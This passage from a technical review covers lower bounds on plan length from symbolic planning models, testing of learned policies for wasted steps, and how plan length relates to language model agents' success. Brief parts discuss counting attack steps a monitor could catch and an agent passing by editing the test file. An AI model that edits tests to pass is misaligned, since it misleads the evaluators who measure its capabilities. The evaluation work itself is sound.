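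In practice, LM-cut often comes close. Helmert and Domshlak introduced it in 2009, and *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (Gestrin and Seipp, 2026) lists it among the field's foundational estimates. LM-cut uses h-max to find a set of actions, at least one of which must appear in every relaxed plan. It adds the cost of the cheapest action in the set to the estimate, then subtracts that amount from the cost of every action in the set. It repeats these steps until h-max reaches zero. Because of the subtraction, no action contributes more than its full cost to the total, so the total remains a lower bound. *New Admissible Heuristics for Domain-Independent Planning* (Haslum, Bonet and Geffner, 2005) had already used the more general idea of adding lower bounds together. On the truck task, LM-cut finds the ten loadings, the ten unloadings and the drive to B, and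 so reaches 21.

| Estimate | Relation to n* | Computing time | Ten packages (n* = 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h-max | Lower bound | Polynomial | 3 |
| LM-cut | Lower bound | Polynomial | 21 |
| h+ | Lower bound | NP-hard in general | 21 |
| h-FF | Above or below | Polynomial | 21 |
| h-add | Above or below | Polynomial | 30 |

Planners need a new estimate for every state they look at, often millions per task, so they give up some accuracy for speed. Gestrin and Seipp compare existing estimates on both. An evaluator who wants a step count needs only one estimate, for the starting state, and can use a slow one. On one satellite-control task, Betz and Helmert's planner spent about five seconds on h+ calculations for each state it expanded, which is very slow for a search but acceptable for an evaluator.

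### Capacity limits and the Towers of Hanoi

Now suppose that the truck can hold only one package. The model needs a new fact, "truck empty". Loading requires this fact and deletes it, and unloading adds it back. Each package now needs its own round trip of four steps (drive, load, drive, unload), so n* rises from 22 to 40. The relaxed estimates don't change, because "truck empty" is true at the start and stays true in the relaxed task however much the agent loads. h-add, which overestimated n* before, is still 30 and now underestimates it.

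With m packages and room for k of them in the truck,

n* = 2m + 2⌈m/k⌉ and h+ = 2m + 1.

As m grows, h+/n* approaches k/(k + 1). The relaxation then counts about half of the steps if the truck holds one package, about two thirds if it holds two, and nearly all of them if it holds many.

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle is a much worse case. A player has to move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With ten discs, this takes at least 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 moves. The standard encoding uses facts such as "disc 1 is on disc 2" and "disc 10 is on peg 1", and a disc can move only if nothing is on top of it. At the start, nine of the ten goal facts are already true, because each smaller disc is on the same disc it must be on at the end. Only the goal fact about the largest disc is false.

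The relaxed plan takes the smaller discs off one by one and then moves the largest disc to its new peg. The target peg still counts as clear after discs land on it, and the smaller discs still count as being on their old neighbours, so the plan doesn't need to rebuild the stack. This takes one move per disc, so h+ = 10. An eleventh disc would add one to h+ but more than double n*.

h-max and h-add also give 10 for this puzzle, because the relaxed plan is a single chain with no costs to share or to count twice. So an evaluator who finds that several relaxed estimates agree cannot conclude that they are accurate. They may all be missing the same deletions.

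Every action in a shortest relaxed plan has to add at least one new fact, so h+ can never exceed the number of facts in the model. This general limit explains the size of the error. Helmert and Mattmüller conclude that if the shortest real plans in a domain grow faster than the size of the task description, h+/n* falls towards zero.

### When the relaxation is accurate

The relaxation is exact when a shortest plan never needs anything it has deleted. In a maze, for example, each move deletes the agent's old position, but a shortest route never returns to a square it has left, so h+ = n*.

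A practical check is to run the relaxed plan in the real task, with all deletions applied. If the plan works, its length is an upper bound on n*. If it is also a shortest relaxed plan, then n* ≤ h+ ≤ n*, so the estimate is exact. If the plan fails, the step where it fails indicates what the relaxation left out. In the truck task, the plan fails at the first unloading because the truck is still at B.

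Helmert and Mattmüller studied how far h+ can fall short of n* in seven benchmark domains where plan length grows only in proportion to task size. For each domain, they found the lowest ratio of h+ to n* as tasks grow without limit. Betz and Helmert later measured h+ and h-max in five of these domains, on tasks small enough to solve exactly.

| Domain | What the relaxation leaves out | Worst case for h+/n* | h+/n* on solved tasks | h-max on solved tasks |
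|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miconic-STRIPS (lift and passengers) | Second visits to a floor | 86% | 99–100% | 3 |
| Logistics (trucks and planes) | Return trips | 75% | 90–100% | 4–6 |
| Miconic-Simple-ADL (passengers board automatically) | Second visits to a floor | 75% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gripper (robot carrying balls) | Return trips | 67% | 70–82% | 2 |
| Satellite (cameras in orbit) | Repeated turns, switching cameras off | 50% | 89–100% | 3 |
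| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | Putting blocks down, rebuilding stacks | 25% | 53–75% | 4–12 |
| Schedule (machine shop) | Repainting, repolishing, waiting | 25% | Not tested | Not tested |

The worst cases in the last two rows come from work that the agent has to undo and redo. In one Blocksworld task, ten blocks are stacked on an eleventh, and the agent has to build the same stack of ten on a twelfth. The real plan takes 38 steps because the agent must take the stack apart and rebuild it. The relaxed plan takes 11. It lifts the ten blocks in turn and puts the lowest one on the twelfth, and the other nine still count as stacked. In Schedule, shaping a part on the lathe removes its paint and polish, but the relaxed plan only has to shape the part, which still counts as painted and polished.

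h+ looks more accurate on most of the solved tasks than in the worst cases. These tasks may slightly overstate its accuracy, because A* more easily solves tasks on which its estimate is accurate. Even so, h+ was much more accurate than h-max, which was 3 on a lift task with an n* of 99. Helmert and Mattmüller show that h-max can be an arbitrarily small fraction of n* in all seven domains.

An evaluator cannot correct a relaxed estimate by multiplying it by a standard factor, because the right factor is close to 1 for the lift and can reach 4 for blocks. Within one domain, the evaluator can solve some small tasks exactly to see how far h+ falls short, but the gap can be wider on larger tasks. In Gripper, h+ drops from 82% of n* with four balls to 70% with sixteen. Errors like these need not make a ranking inaccurate. Debnath and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.93 between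 n* and h-add, another relaxed estimate.

### Dead ends and resources that run out

The largest error occurs when the real task is impossible but the relaxed one is not. Suppose a truck has one unit of fuel and needs two drives to reach its destination. The first drive uses up the fuel, so the truck never arrives and n* is infinite. In the relaxed task, the fuel is still there after the first drive, so h+ = 2.

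Hoffmann (2005), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, checked 30 benchmark domains, including all those from the first four International Planning Competitions, for dead ends, which are states from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. In 24 of the domains, either there are no dead ends or h+ is infinite in all of them. The other six contain dead ends where h+ is finite. One of these six is a lift domain with rules about who may enter which floor and in which direction the lift may travel.

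Hoffmann also asked whether a search that moves to states with lower h+ values can get stuck. A local minimum is a region of states that the search cannot leave without moving to a state with a higher estimate. In 17 of the 24 domains, the number of steps needed to escape a local minimum has a limit that does not grow with the task, and 13 of these 17 domains have no local minima. In 12 of the 17, there is also such a limit for escaping flat regions, where the estimate does not change. With exact values of h+, FF's search method would solve any task in these 12 domains in polynomial time.

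Gripper is among the easiest of Hoffmann's domains, although h+ underestimates the number of steps it requires by up to a third. The estimate still falls as the robot delivers the balls, so h+ may help an evaluator track an agent's progress even in domains where it does not estimate the total number of steps accurately.

The problem remains if the fuel level is written as a number. Hoffmann's Metric-FF ignores every decrease in a numeric quantity, so a tank that starts with ten litres never holds less.

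Lower bounds that take limited resources into account usually rely on knowledge of the particular domain. Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write such bounds, each with a proof that it never overestimates, and used a proof checker to verify the proofs. In the Spanner domain, a worker walks to a gate to tighten nuts and picks up spanners on the way, each of which works only once. If L nuts are loose, the worker carries C usable spanners and the gate is D moves away, the bound is

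L + max(0, L − C) + D.

With five loose nuts, no spanners in hand and a gate six moves away, the LeanPlan bound is 16 steps. The relaxation, h+, gives 12 because it lets the worker use one spanner for all five nuts. If there are only three spanners, the LeanPlan bound indicates a dead end, but h+ is still 12.

With bounds of this kind, LeanPlan found shortest plans for 281 of 900 competition tasks, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading planner that works on any domain. Both left more than two thirds unsolved, so planners often cannot find the exact n* even with a complete model.

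Another approach keeps the deletions but ignores most of the facts. A pattern database solves a small part of the task exactly, such as the movements of a single package. If no action affects more than one part, the sum of the parts' costs is a lower bound on n*. In the truck example, each package adds one loading and one unloading, so the bound is 20. According to Helmert and Mattmüller, such sums are at least 50% of n* in Schedule, twice the figure for h+, but can be close to 0% in Blocksworld. An evaluator can compute both h+ and the sum and use the larger, which is still a lower bound.

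### Attack graphs

Security researchers use a similar simplification to study break-ins. An attack graph shows how an intruder could combine the weaknesses in a network. Each exploit has preconditions, such as a connection to a server that runs a vulnerable program, and gives the intruder something new, such as an account on that server. Attack graphs often assume that intruders never lose access they have gained. In STRIPS terms, exploits add facts and delete none, so the attack graph describes a delete relaxation. This assumption makes large networks manageable to analyze, because the analyst only has to work out which kinds of access an intruder can gain, not every possible combination of them.

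Real intruders sometimes lose access, for example when an exploit crashes the program it attacks or a defender resets a stolen password. The relaxed count ignores such setbacks. They can only add steps to the shortest attack, so the count remains a lower bound, but it would be a poor basis for predicting how many steps an actual attack will take.

Analysts have also used the length of the shortest attack path to measure security, reasoning that a longer path means more work for the intruder. The result depends on how they count actions. Suppose an intruder can log in to a database only with a stolen password and a connection to the internal network. One exploit provides the password, another provides the connection, and the login is a third action. Here h-max is 2 because the longest chain is one exploit followed by the login, but h+ is 3 because it counts every action the intruder has to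 carry out. h+ is the relevant count for a monitor that could catch any of these actions, since the monitor has three chances.

Path length doesn't measure how hard each exploit is. Three exploits with published code may take an afternoon, while a single exploit for an unknown weakness may take months. An exploit is also closer to a milestone than to a step, because an agent may need many steps to complete it.

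### The need for a complete list of actions

A lower bound from a symbolic model holds only for agents limited to the model's actions. Suppose the model of the truck task leaves out a forklift that can load or unload all ten packages at once. An agent that uses the forklift needs four steps (drive, load, drive, unload), but the lower bound from the model is still 21.

Mistakes in the other direction are less serious. If the model includes an action that the agent cannot take, or leaves out a precondition, it allows more plans than the real task. Its minimum may then be too low but not too high, so the lower bound may be weaker but is still valid. A modeller who needs a lower bound should therefore include doubtful actions and drop doubtful preconditions.

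The same principle helps with chance and missing information. If an action has several possible results, the modeller can list each result as a separate action, which assumes that the agent is always lucky. The modeller can also assume that the agent already has the information it needs, since searching for it only adds steps. Shani's method, however, counts these search steps. It allows an action only if its preconditions hold in every situation that the agent still considers possible, and it includes sensing actions that rule some of these situations out. This gives a more realistic estimate for a careful agent, but an agent that guesses correctly could need fewer steps.

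Models can also contain mistakes. LeanPlan checks the assumptions behind each proof before it uses a bound. This check revealed that one task from the 2023 planning competition marked a tile as clear while a robot was on it, so a second robot could have moved onto the same tile. The organizers have since corrected the task.

A modeller can list every possible action in a puzzle, board game or simulated warehouse, but rarely in an open-ended computer task. An agent with a command line can run any installed program with any options, download others or write its own. The effect of a command may also depend on files that the modeller has never seen. Because one command can run a whole script, almost any list of separate commands leaves out a shorter route. An evaluator can still model such a task at the level of exploits or milestones, but the model then gives the minimum number of exploits or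 milestones, and an agent may complete several of them in a single step.

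## Using cost bounds to judge a learned policy

Planning researchers use action-policy testing to study how close a particular agent comes to the minimum, which a lower bound from a symbolic model doesn't show. They run a trained policy from many starting states and look for states where it did worse than it had to. Most of the studies below come from Saarland University in Germany and its collaborators.

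### When a long run is the policy's fault

Earlier tests of learned policies looked for situations that ended in failure, such as a car crash. Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, objected that some failures are unavoidable, and that a policy is only to blame if another policy would have done better. They call a state s a bug in a policy if the policy's run from s costs more than the cheapest plan from s. When every action costs 1, the cost is the number of steps, so s is a bug if

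T(s) > n*(s),

with both counted from s. The difference, T(s) − n*(s), is the number of wasted steps. If the policy never reaches the goal, T(s) is infinite. The policies and tasks in their study are deterministic, so each state has a single value of T.

A state can be a bug even if the policy's next action is correct, because the definition covers the whole remaining run. The truck that has to fetch ten packages from B has room for all of them and needs at least 22 steps. A policy that carries only two packages per trip would make five round trips and take 30 steps: ten drives, ten loadings and ten unloadings. Its first action, driving to B, is correct, but the starting state is still a bug.

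The waste comes later. Once the policy has loaded two packages, it could finish in 19 more steps by loading the other eight, driving back and unloading all ten. It drives back at once instead, and from there it needs at least 20. That drive used a step and left the goal one step further away, so it wasted two. In general, a step from s to s′ wastes

1 + n*(s′) − n*(s)

steps, and these amounts add up to T − n* over a successful run. The policy returns too early on four of its five trips, so it wastes eight steps in total.

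### What an upper and a lower bound can prove

Evaluators seldom know n*. People mostly train policies for tasks that are too large for optimal planning. They may still have a lower bound L, such as a relaxed estimate, and an upper bound U, which is the length of any plan that works. After running the policy, they can compare T with both:

- If T > U, the state is a bug, because a shorter plan exists. The policy wasted at least T − U steps.
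- If T = L, the state is not a bug, because no plan is shorter than L.
- If T is more than L but no more than U, the bounds leave the question open.

Suppose the evaluator of the truck policy doesn't know that the minimum is 22. The relaxation gives a lower bound of 21, and a quick planner finds a 24-step plan with two round trips. The policy took 30 steps, so it wasted at least 30 − 24 = 6 steps and at most 30 − 21 = 9.

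A second policy that finishes in 22 steps is optimal, but the evaluator cannot prove this from the bounds. Its run still lowers the upper bound to 22, because every successful run is also a plan. The evaluator then knows that the second policy wasted at most one step and that the first wasted at least eight.

An evaluator needs only the upper bound to prove a bug. Steinmetz and colleagues show that lower bounds add nothing to the proof, even when the evaluator compares two states. Suppose the policy takes many more steps from s than from another state, and the bounds show that the minimum number of steps cannot differ by as much. This proves that s is a bug, but in every such case the upper bound for s is already below T(s), which is enough to prove it. To prove waste, an evaluator must therefore find a better plan. The lower bound can show that a policy wasted no steps, or limit how many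 it can have wasted.

### Searching for a better plan

A test oracle is a program that tries to prove that a given state is a bug. It usually misses some bugs, so the share of states it flags is a lower bound on the share that are bugs.

Steinmetz and colleagues tested several oracles on ASNets, neural networks that learn a policy they can apply to any task in a planning domain. They chose tasks that the policy could solve and used random walks to generate up to 200 test states for each. They biased the walks towards states from which the policy needed many steps or failed.

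One oracle used Aras, an existing program that looks for improvements to a finished plan. Another tried every sequence of up to two actions and then let the policy continue. A third, for domains where actions can be reversed, checked whether going back to an earlier state and starting again from there took fewer steps, which it rarely did.

| Domain | Tasks the policy solved | Solved test states with a cheaper plan |
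|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 35 of 35 | 90.2% |
| Satellite | 16 of 20 | 74.9% |
| MatchingBlocksworld | 6 of 51 | 60.0% |
| Blocksworld | 24 of 30 | 56.5% |
| Floortile | 14 of 20 | 49.0% |
| Transport | 24 of 60 | 48.8% |
| Storage | 7 of 30 | 23.4% |
| VisitAll | 21 of 79 | 23.1% |
| Scanalyzer | 50 of 50 | 16.3% |
| Spanner | 40 of 40 | 0% |

The last column combines all the oracles and covers only test states from which the policy reached the goal. A policy's success rate is a poor guide to its efficiency. The Gripper policy solved every task but took a detour from at least nine in ten test states, while the Scanalyzer policy also solved everything and was caught far less often. (In the Spanner tasks, every plan had the minimum cost, so there was nothing to find.)

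These figures probably overstate how often the policies waste steps in ordinary use, because the random walks were biased toward bad states. Without that bias, the share falls to 33.8% in Blocksworld and 38.3% in Satellite. Some percentages are also based on few states. In Floortile, the policy solved an average of only 1.5 test states per task.

Many of the outright failures were unavoidable. MatchingBlocksworld and Floortile contain dead ends, and only 1.1% of the test states on which the policy failed in MatchingBlocksworld, and 4.6% in Floortile, were solvable.

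### Comparing easier and harder states

An evaluator can sometimes prove that a failure was avoidable without searching for a plan. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, borrowed the method from software testing, where a tester may not know a program's correct output but may know how two outputs should be related. If state t is easier than state s, and the policy succeeds from s but fails from t, then the failure from t was avoidable. They made states easier or harder with small changes, such as removing a car from the road or adding one. (The delete relaxation, by contrast, changes every action in the task.)

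They tested policies for the games LunarLander, BipedalWalker and Highway, where a car has to avoid traffic. Highway and LunarLander involve chance during play, so a state counts as a bug if the policy's probability of failure is higher than the lowest any policy could achieve. They estimated each probability from 50 runs and compared each test state with up to 500 harder ones.

In Highway, the only game where they could compute the exact answer, their oracle found an average of 553.2 bugs, compared with 588.7 for a perfect oracle. In LunarLander, at least half of the policy's failures on the test states were unavoidable.

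Fifty runs give a rough estimate of the failure probability. If the true probability is 20%, the standard error is about six percentage points. With hundreds of comparisons, the policy may appear to do better from some harder states by luck. Eniser and colleagues leave proper confidence bounds to future work.

Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, extended the idea from failures to costs. Their program analyzes the symbolic model and computes a number D(s, t) that satisfies

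D(s, t) ≤ n*(s) − n*(t).

If D(s, t) is 3, t is at least three steps closer to the goal than s. If it is −2, t is at most two steps further away. A plan of u steps from s therefore gives an upper bound for t:

n*(t) ≤ u − D(s, t).

Suppose someone has found a plan of 24 steps from s, and D(s, t) = −2. Then the goal can be reached from t in at most 26 steps. If the policy takes 30 steps from t, it takes at least four more than necessary, and showing this requires no search for a plan from t. The program stores the lowest upper bound found for each state and uses every new run or plan to improve the bounds of related states.

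Eisenhut and colleagues tested the same ASNets policies on the same domains except Spanner, using random walks that did not favour bad states. They got the best overall results by combining the stored bounds with Aras and a standard search. This combined oracle flagged 84.1% of the test states in Gripper, 82.0% in VisitAll, 58.1% in Satellite, 35.4% in Transport, 34.7% in Blocksworld, 32.6% in Storage, 19.3% in Scanalyzer, 9.6% in MatchingBlocksworld and 5.0% in Floortile. These figures count both detours and avoidable failures.

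An evaluator cannot assume that unflagged states are free of waste. In Blocksworld, all the oracles together flagged 69.2% of the states, twice as many as the combined oracle alone.

### Comparing policies from the same training run

Training a neural network produces many intermediate versions, which usually go unused. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) uses 20 of them to test the version chosen for use. If any of them reaches the goal from a given state at a lower cost than the chosen version does, that state is a bug.

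They can also combine parts of different runs. Suppose the tested policy takes 30 steps to reach the goal. If another policy can reach the goal in 10 steps from the state the tested policy reached after 12, a 22-step plan exists. A policy that never reaches the goal can still help if it finds a shortcut to a later state on the tested policy's route. To save time, the oracle tries only five of the 20 policies on a state and gives priority to those that have found bugs most often.

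The table gives the share of solved test states for which each method found a lower-cost plan, on tasks from the learning track of the 2023 planning competition.

| Domain | Stored bounds and search | Policy comparison | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | 79.4% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Blocksworld | 33.4% | 68.5% | 77.4% |
| Miconic | 51.9% | 61.2% | 63.2% |
| Transport | 36.9% | 47.1% | 56.3% |
| Satellite | 47.0% | 36.1% | 50.9% |
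| Childsnack | 42.4% | 25.7% | 42.8% |
| Rovers | 37.5% | 29.3% | 37.7% |
| Floortile | 31.6% | 23.3% | 32.4% |
| Sokoban | 28.5% | 5.3% | 28.5% |
| Ferry | 7.0% | 16.2% | 17.6% |

Policy comparison found about twice as many bugs as the older method in Blocksworld but hardly any in Sokoban. Policies from one training run may share the same weaknesses, so it helps to have a source of plans that doesn't depend on the training. (These Spanner tasks evidently allow detours, unlike the ones in the 2022 study.)

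A policy can waste few steps even when a high percentage of states are bugs, because a single unnecessary step is enough to make a state a bug. Sievers and colleagues also ran ten policies from each task's normal starting state and kept the best plan. This lowered the average plan cost by 1.6% in Blocksworld (from 189.2 to 186.2) and by 7.5% in Satellite (from 58.6 to 54.2). The true waste could be larger, since the best of the ten plans may still be far from the minimum cost. Eisenhut and colleagues note that their bounds give a minimum for the waste at each state, but they leave studying its size to future work. For an evaluator interested in step counts, the size of the waste matters more than the share of states with some waste.

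### Avoidable harm and the decision that caused it

The same reasoning applies to safety. In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) study tasks in which an action can have several possible results. They call a policy safe from a state if no possible series of results leads to an unsafe state. A state is a bug if the policy is unsafe from it but another policy would be safe.

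If a car accelerates into a wall, every earlier state on its route from which it could have stayed safe counts as a bug, even a corner it turned long before. To find the decision responsible, Jain and colleagues define a fault as an action by the policy that can lead from a safe state to one where no policy can guarantee safety. They search for faults by working backwards along an unsafe run.

They tested neural networks trained by reinforcement learning on puzzles, control problems such as balancing a pole, and a task in which a truck must not drive off the end of a line. Their algorithm, TarjanSafe, found at least one fault in 86% of the unsafe runs, and almost always exactly one. Most checks of a single state took a fraction of a second. Proving that harm was avoidable can be much easier than proving that steps were wasted, because the alternative policy doesn't have to reach the goal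 and can stay in a safe loop forever.

These checks can be slow. Schmalz and Jain's *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) presents tasks with d layers and only 2d + 2 states in which TarjanSafe has to follow 2^d paths. A task with 30 layers has 62 states and more than a billion such paths. The paper's new algorithm, iPI, avoids this exponential growth and performs about as well as TarjanSafe on the original benchmarks.

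The position of a fault also matters for monitoring. Suppose an unsafe run reaches harm at step 40 and its only fault is at step 13. A monitor that blocks step 13 leaves the agent with a safe way to continue. Once the agent takes that step, a safe outcome may depend on luck or outside help.

### The policy has to run first

All these tests of waste measured T by running the policy. Before running the truck policy, the evaluator knew only that it would need at least 21 steps. Even with a 24-step plan available, the policy could take more than 24 steps, so bounds on the minimum cannot replace running the policy to find T.

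This is a minor problem for a small network. Steinmetz and colleagues report that an ASNets policy typically needs at least 0.2 seconds per decision, so a run of 300 steps takes about a minute. But running a language model agent may be the expense the evaluator hoped to avoid.

After a run, the bounds show how much a better agent could improve on it. The truck policy took 30 steps. The known plan takes 24, and no agent limited to the same actions could take fewer than 21. An evaluator of a dangerous task can use the same calculation to judge whether a future model might need far fewer steps than today's models do.

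### Testing language model agents in the same way

None of these studies tested a language model agent. To apply their methods to one, an evaluator would first need a way to restore a state. Eniser and colleagues' method needs only a simulator that can be set to a chosen state, carry out an action and fix the random seed, not a symbolic model. For an agent that works in a shell, the evaluator could save a copy of the virtual machine. The agent also chooses its commands based on the conversation so far, so the evaluator would have to save the transcript and any notes too. Restoring the machine would not undo an email the agent had sent or a change it had made to a record on someone else's server.

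The evaluator would also need an automatic test of the goal that is strict enough to exclude cheating. If an agent passes by editing the test file, the length of that run becomes a false upper bound on the number of steps needed, and runs that actually reach the goal look inefficient by comparison.

Cost is the hardest requirement. Language model agents vary from run to run, so comparing single runs may only measure luck. AISI paid an average of $10 per run in its cyber tests. At that price, 50 runs from one state would cost about $500, and comparing that state with 500 others, at 50 runs each, would bring the total to about $250,000. Evaluators could save money by using successful runs they already have from other models, much as Sievers and colleagues use leftover policies.

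In the server example, the shortest of the ten runs took six steps, so n* is at most 6 and the 40-step run wasted at least 34 steps. The true minimum is 2, so the run actually wasted 38. However, the minimum assumes complete knowledge of the machine, so nearly every run by an agent new to it would count as a bug under the strict definition. It is fairer to compare the agent with others that start with the same information, averaging over several runs so that one lucky guess doesn't set the standard.

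For most shell tasks, the evaluator has no complete list of actions, and so has no useful lower bound on the number of steps. The evaluator can still tell that an agent wasted steps if another agent finished the same task in fewer, but can't use such comparisons to confirm that an agent wasted none.

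## Whether plan length predicts what language model agents do

Bounds and known plans show what is possible, but not how many steps a particular agent will take. An estimate that takes little compute could still help if it rose and fell with the agent's step count, T. For a relaxed estimate to do this, it has to correlate with the minimum step count, n*, and n* has to correlate with how often the agent succeeds and how many steps it takes when it does.

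Researchers have mostly tested these links separately, using language models that write a whole plan in one reply. On small puzzles, relaxed estimates track n* very well. Among tasks of the same kind, language models also succeed less often as n* grows, but n* predicts success poorly across different kinds of task. It also leaves out most of what an agent does in an unfamiliar environment.

### Ranking small puzzles

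Debnath and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.93 between n* and a relaxed estimate. They generated 200 instances in each of seven domains and found n* by breadth-first search, which checks every one-step plan, then every two-step plan, and so on. They capped the search at 12 steps and 5,000 states and kept only the instances it solved.

They trained their learned estimators on three domains (Depot, Rovers and Satellite) and used Gripper to decide when to stop training. They tested on the other three domains, Blocksworld, Logistics and Mystery Blocksworld (Blocksworld with meaningless names for its facts and actions). The figure of 0.93 is the average over these three test domains.

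| Estimate | Blocksworld | Logistics | Mystery Blocksworld | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h-add | 0.894 | 0.976 | 0.923 | 0.931 |
| Language model's rating | 0.845 | 0.909 | 0.723 | 0.826 |
| Number of unmet goal facts | 0.764 | 0.969 | 0.673 | 0.802 |
| Linear regression on 28 features | 0.644 | 0.889 | 0.587 | 0.707 |
| Number of objects | 0.764 | 0.544 | 0.662 | 0.657 |
| ARC | 0.294 | 0.652 | 0.254 | 0.400 |

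Debnath and colleagues built a neural network for this purpose called ARC (unrelated to the ARC-AGI-3 games), which looks up similar solved instances from other domains. It did worse than a linear regression that used only part of the same information, and they report this as a negative result.

The language model is Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open-weight model. It received 20 solved examples from the training domains, each with its minimum step count, and then rated 60 new instances per test domain on a scale from 0 to 100. Although it was not trained for this task, it ranked second, behind h-add. Its ratings were worst on Mystery Blocksworld, where the names carry no information. When the model had to choose which of two instances needed the longer plan, the correlation fell to 0.52, perhaps because each instance appeared in only two or three comparisons. Both tests compared the model's answers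 with n*, not with the number of steps the model itself would take.

The "h-add" in this study differs slightly from the textbook version. For each unmet goal fact, it finds the layer of the relaxed task where the fact first appears, then adds up the layer numbers. Both versions give 30 for the truck with ten packages. For the database login that needs a stolen password and a network connection, the layer version gives 2 and the textbook version gives 3. Bonet and Geffner developed h-add in the late 1990s, not in the 1970s as Debnath and colleagues say, although STRIPS does date from 1971.

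Counting unmet goals sometimes works as well as h-add. In this version of Logistics, every unmet goal fact appears in the same layer, so h-add is a fixed multiple of the number of unmet goals and ranks the instances in the same order. The main results still list slightly different correlations for the two, 0.976 and 0.969. On the two Blocksworld domains, h-add was clearly better. In a robot-arm domain that Debnath and colleagues designed, counting goals reached a correlation of only 0.31.

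All these puzzles are short, with a median n* of 4 or 5 and a maximum of 12 in the test domains. Under the same cap, a Towers of Hanoi puzzle could have at most three discs, because four discs need 15 moves. The search solved 63% of the Blocksworld instances, 66.5% of Mystery Blocksworld and 82% of Logistics. The instances it missed are likely to be the hardest, and Debnath and colleagues warn that the correlations may not hold for them.

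A rank correlation, however high, also does not measure how close the estimates are to the true values. On Hanoi puzzles with one to ten discs, h+ ranks the puzzles perfectly, but its estimate for the largest is too low by a factor of about 100.

The result also depends on the mix of tasks. The Rovers instances all need two to five steps, and on them the number of objects and the linear regression's predictions both had correlations below 0.1 with n*. If an evaluator's candidate tasks all need about the same number of steps, any estimate will probably rank them less well than these averages suggest.

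### Success falls as plans get longer

Malek, Choukrani and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-BabyBench*, measured how success changes with plan length in BabyAI, a grid world of rooms, doors and coloured objects. They described the world in text and put the rules and every object's position in the prompt, so a model can't fail because it overlooked something or had to guess a rule. The model has to reply with the full list of moves that takes it to a target object, and a program then executes the list.

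The revised version of the study covers seven models, some from early 2026. The plan lengths come from a hand-coded solver whose routes are close to the shortest possible, although the models occasionally find a shorter one.

| Model | 10 steps or fewer | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–30 | 31 or more | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 88.2% | 88.1% | 72.1% | 59.6% | 36.4% | about 30 |
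| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.7% | 92.9% | 76.9% | 48.1% | 22.2% | about 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3% | 84.5% | 58.5% | 45.4% | 13.1% | about 23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.4% | 19.6% | 17.7% | 8.2% | 6.1% | about 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 38.8% | 8.3% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 2.0% | under 7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17.4% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | under 7 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 12.4% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | under 7 |

The last column is like METR's time horizon, but it uses plan length instead of human time. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate is 76.9% in the 16–20 step group and 48.1% in the 21–30 step group. Malek and colleagues represent these groups by their midpoints, 18 and 25.5 steps, and a straight line between the two points crosses 50% at 25 steps.

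Kimi-K2.5 has the longest 50% length, but Claude Opus 4.6 did better on every group of tasks up to 20 steps. An evaluator who used only the last column to judge which model is more reliable on 12-step tasks would get the wrong answer.

Longer plans usually come from larger grids, so grid size, rather than plan length, could have caused the lower success rates. Malek and colleagues checked this by comparing tasks on grids of the same size. On medium grids, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 97% of tasks in the third with the shortest routes and 38% in the third with the longest. Claude Opus 4.6 did better on a larger grid (80.0%) than on a smaller one (48.3%) when both had 120 obstacles, because the obstacles were further apart on the larger grid.

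The Claude models' written reasoning suggests why length matters here. They work out how far away the target is, propose an L-shaped route with one turn and check whether anything is in the way. If something is, they shift the route by a row or a column and check again. This method finds a nearly shortest route when a clear one exists, but it can't find a route that has to go backwards around an obstacle. The farther away the target is, the more likely something is to block every L-shaped route. So plan length predicts failure partly because of how these models plan and how the grids are laid out. The curve could be different for another model or world.

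Researchers disagree about why models fail on long puzzles, and Malek and colleagues point to two explanations. Shojaee and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, attribute the failures to a limit of reasoning, while Sinha and colleagues (2026) attribute them to errors in carrying out a plan the model already knows. If models mostly fail while carrying out a known plan, every extra step adds another chance of error, and plan length should predict failure in many domains. If they mostly fail to find the plan, length matters less than the amount of search. A Hanoi puzzle can take a thousand moves, but a short rule generates all of them, so a model that knows the rule doesn't need to search.

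LLM-BabyBench suggests that the difficulty is in finding the plan, at least for the strongest models. Malek and colleagues also gave the models ready-made action sequences and asked where the agent would end up. On sequences of 26 or more actions, Kimi-K2.5 was right 93% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 77%, far above their success in writing plans of that length. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different levels, and a model can follow a sequence that never meets an obstacle by tracking only position and direction.

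Length also mattered when the models planned at a higher level. Malek and colleagues asked for a list of subgoals, such as opening a door or picking up a key, and had the solver carry it out exactly as written. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 92% of missions that needed one or two subgoals, 21% of those that needed five or six and none that needed ten or more. The long lists usually failed because they left out a subgoal, such as opening a closed door on the way.

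These results come from single replies, with each model's extended reasoning at its default setting. Malek and colleagues say that the models might handle greater lengths with more reasoning, and newer models might too. The 50% lengths are therefore more likely to change than the general decline is.

The decline also appears in other tasks, though less consistently. Kang (2025), in *Scaling LLM Planning*, generated 2,296 small workflow problems in which a model has to ask the user for missing information and call software services in a workable order. Each problem could be solved in eight steps or fewer. For most models, the length of the shortest plan was the best predictor of whether the model's plan would work. But with a more concise prompt, it was not a significant predictor for Llama 3.3-70B, Mixtral 8x22B or Qwen 2.5-72B. The narrow range of lengths may have made a relationship hard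 to detect.

### Tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty

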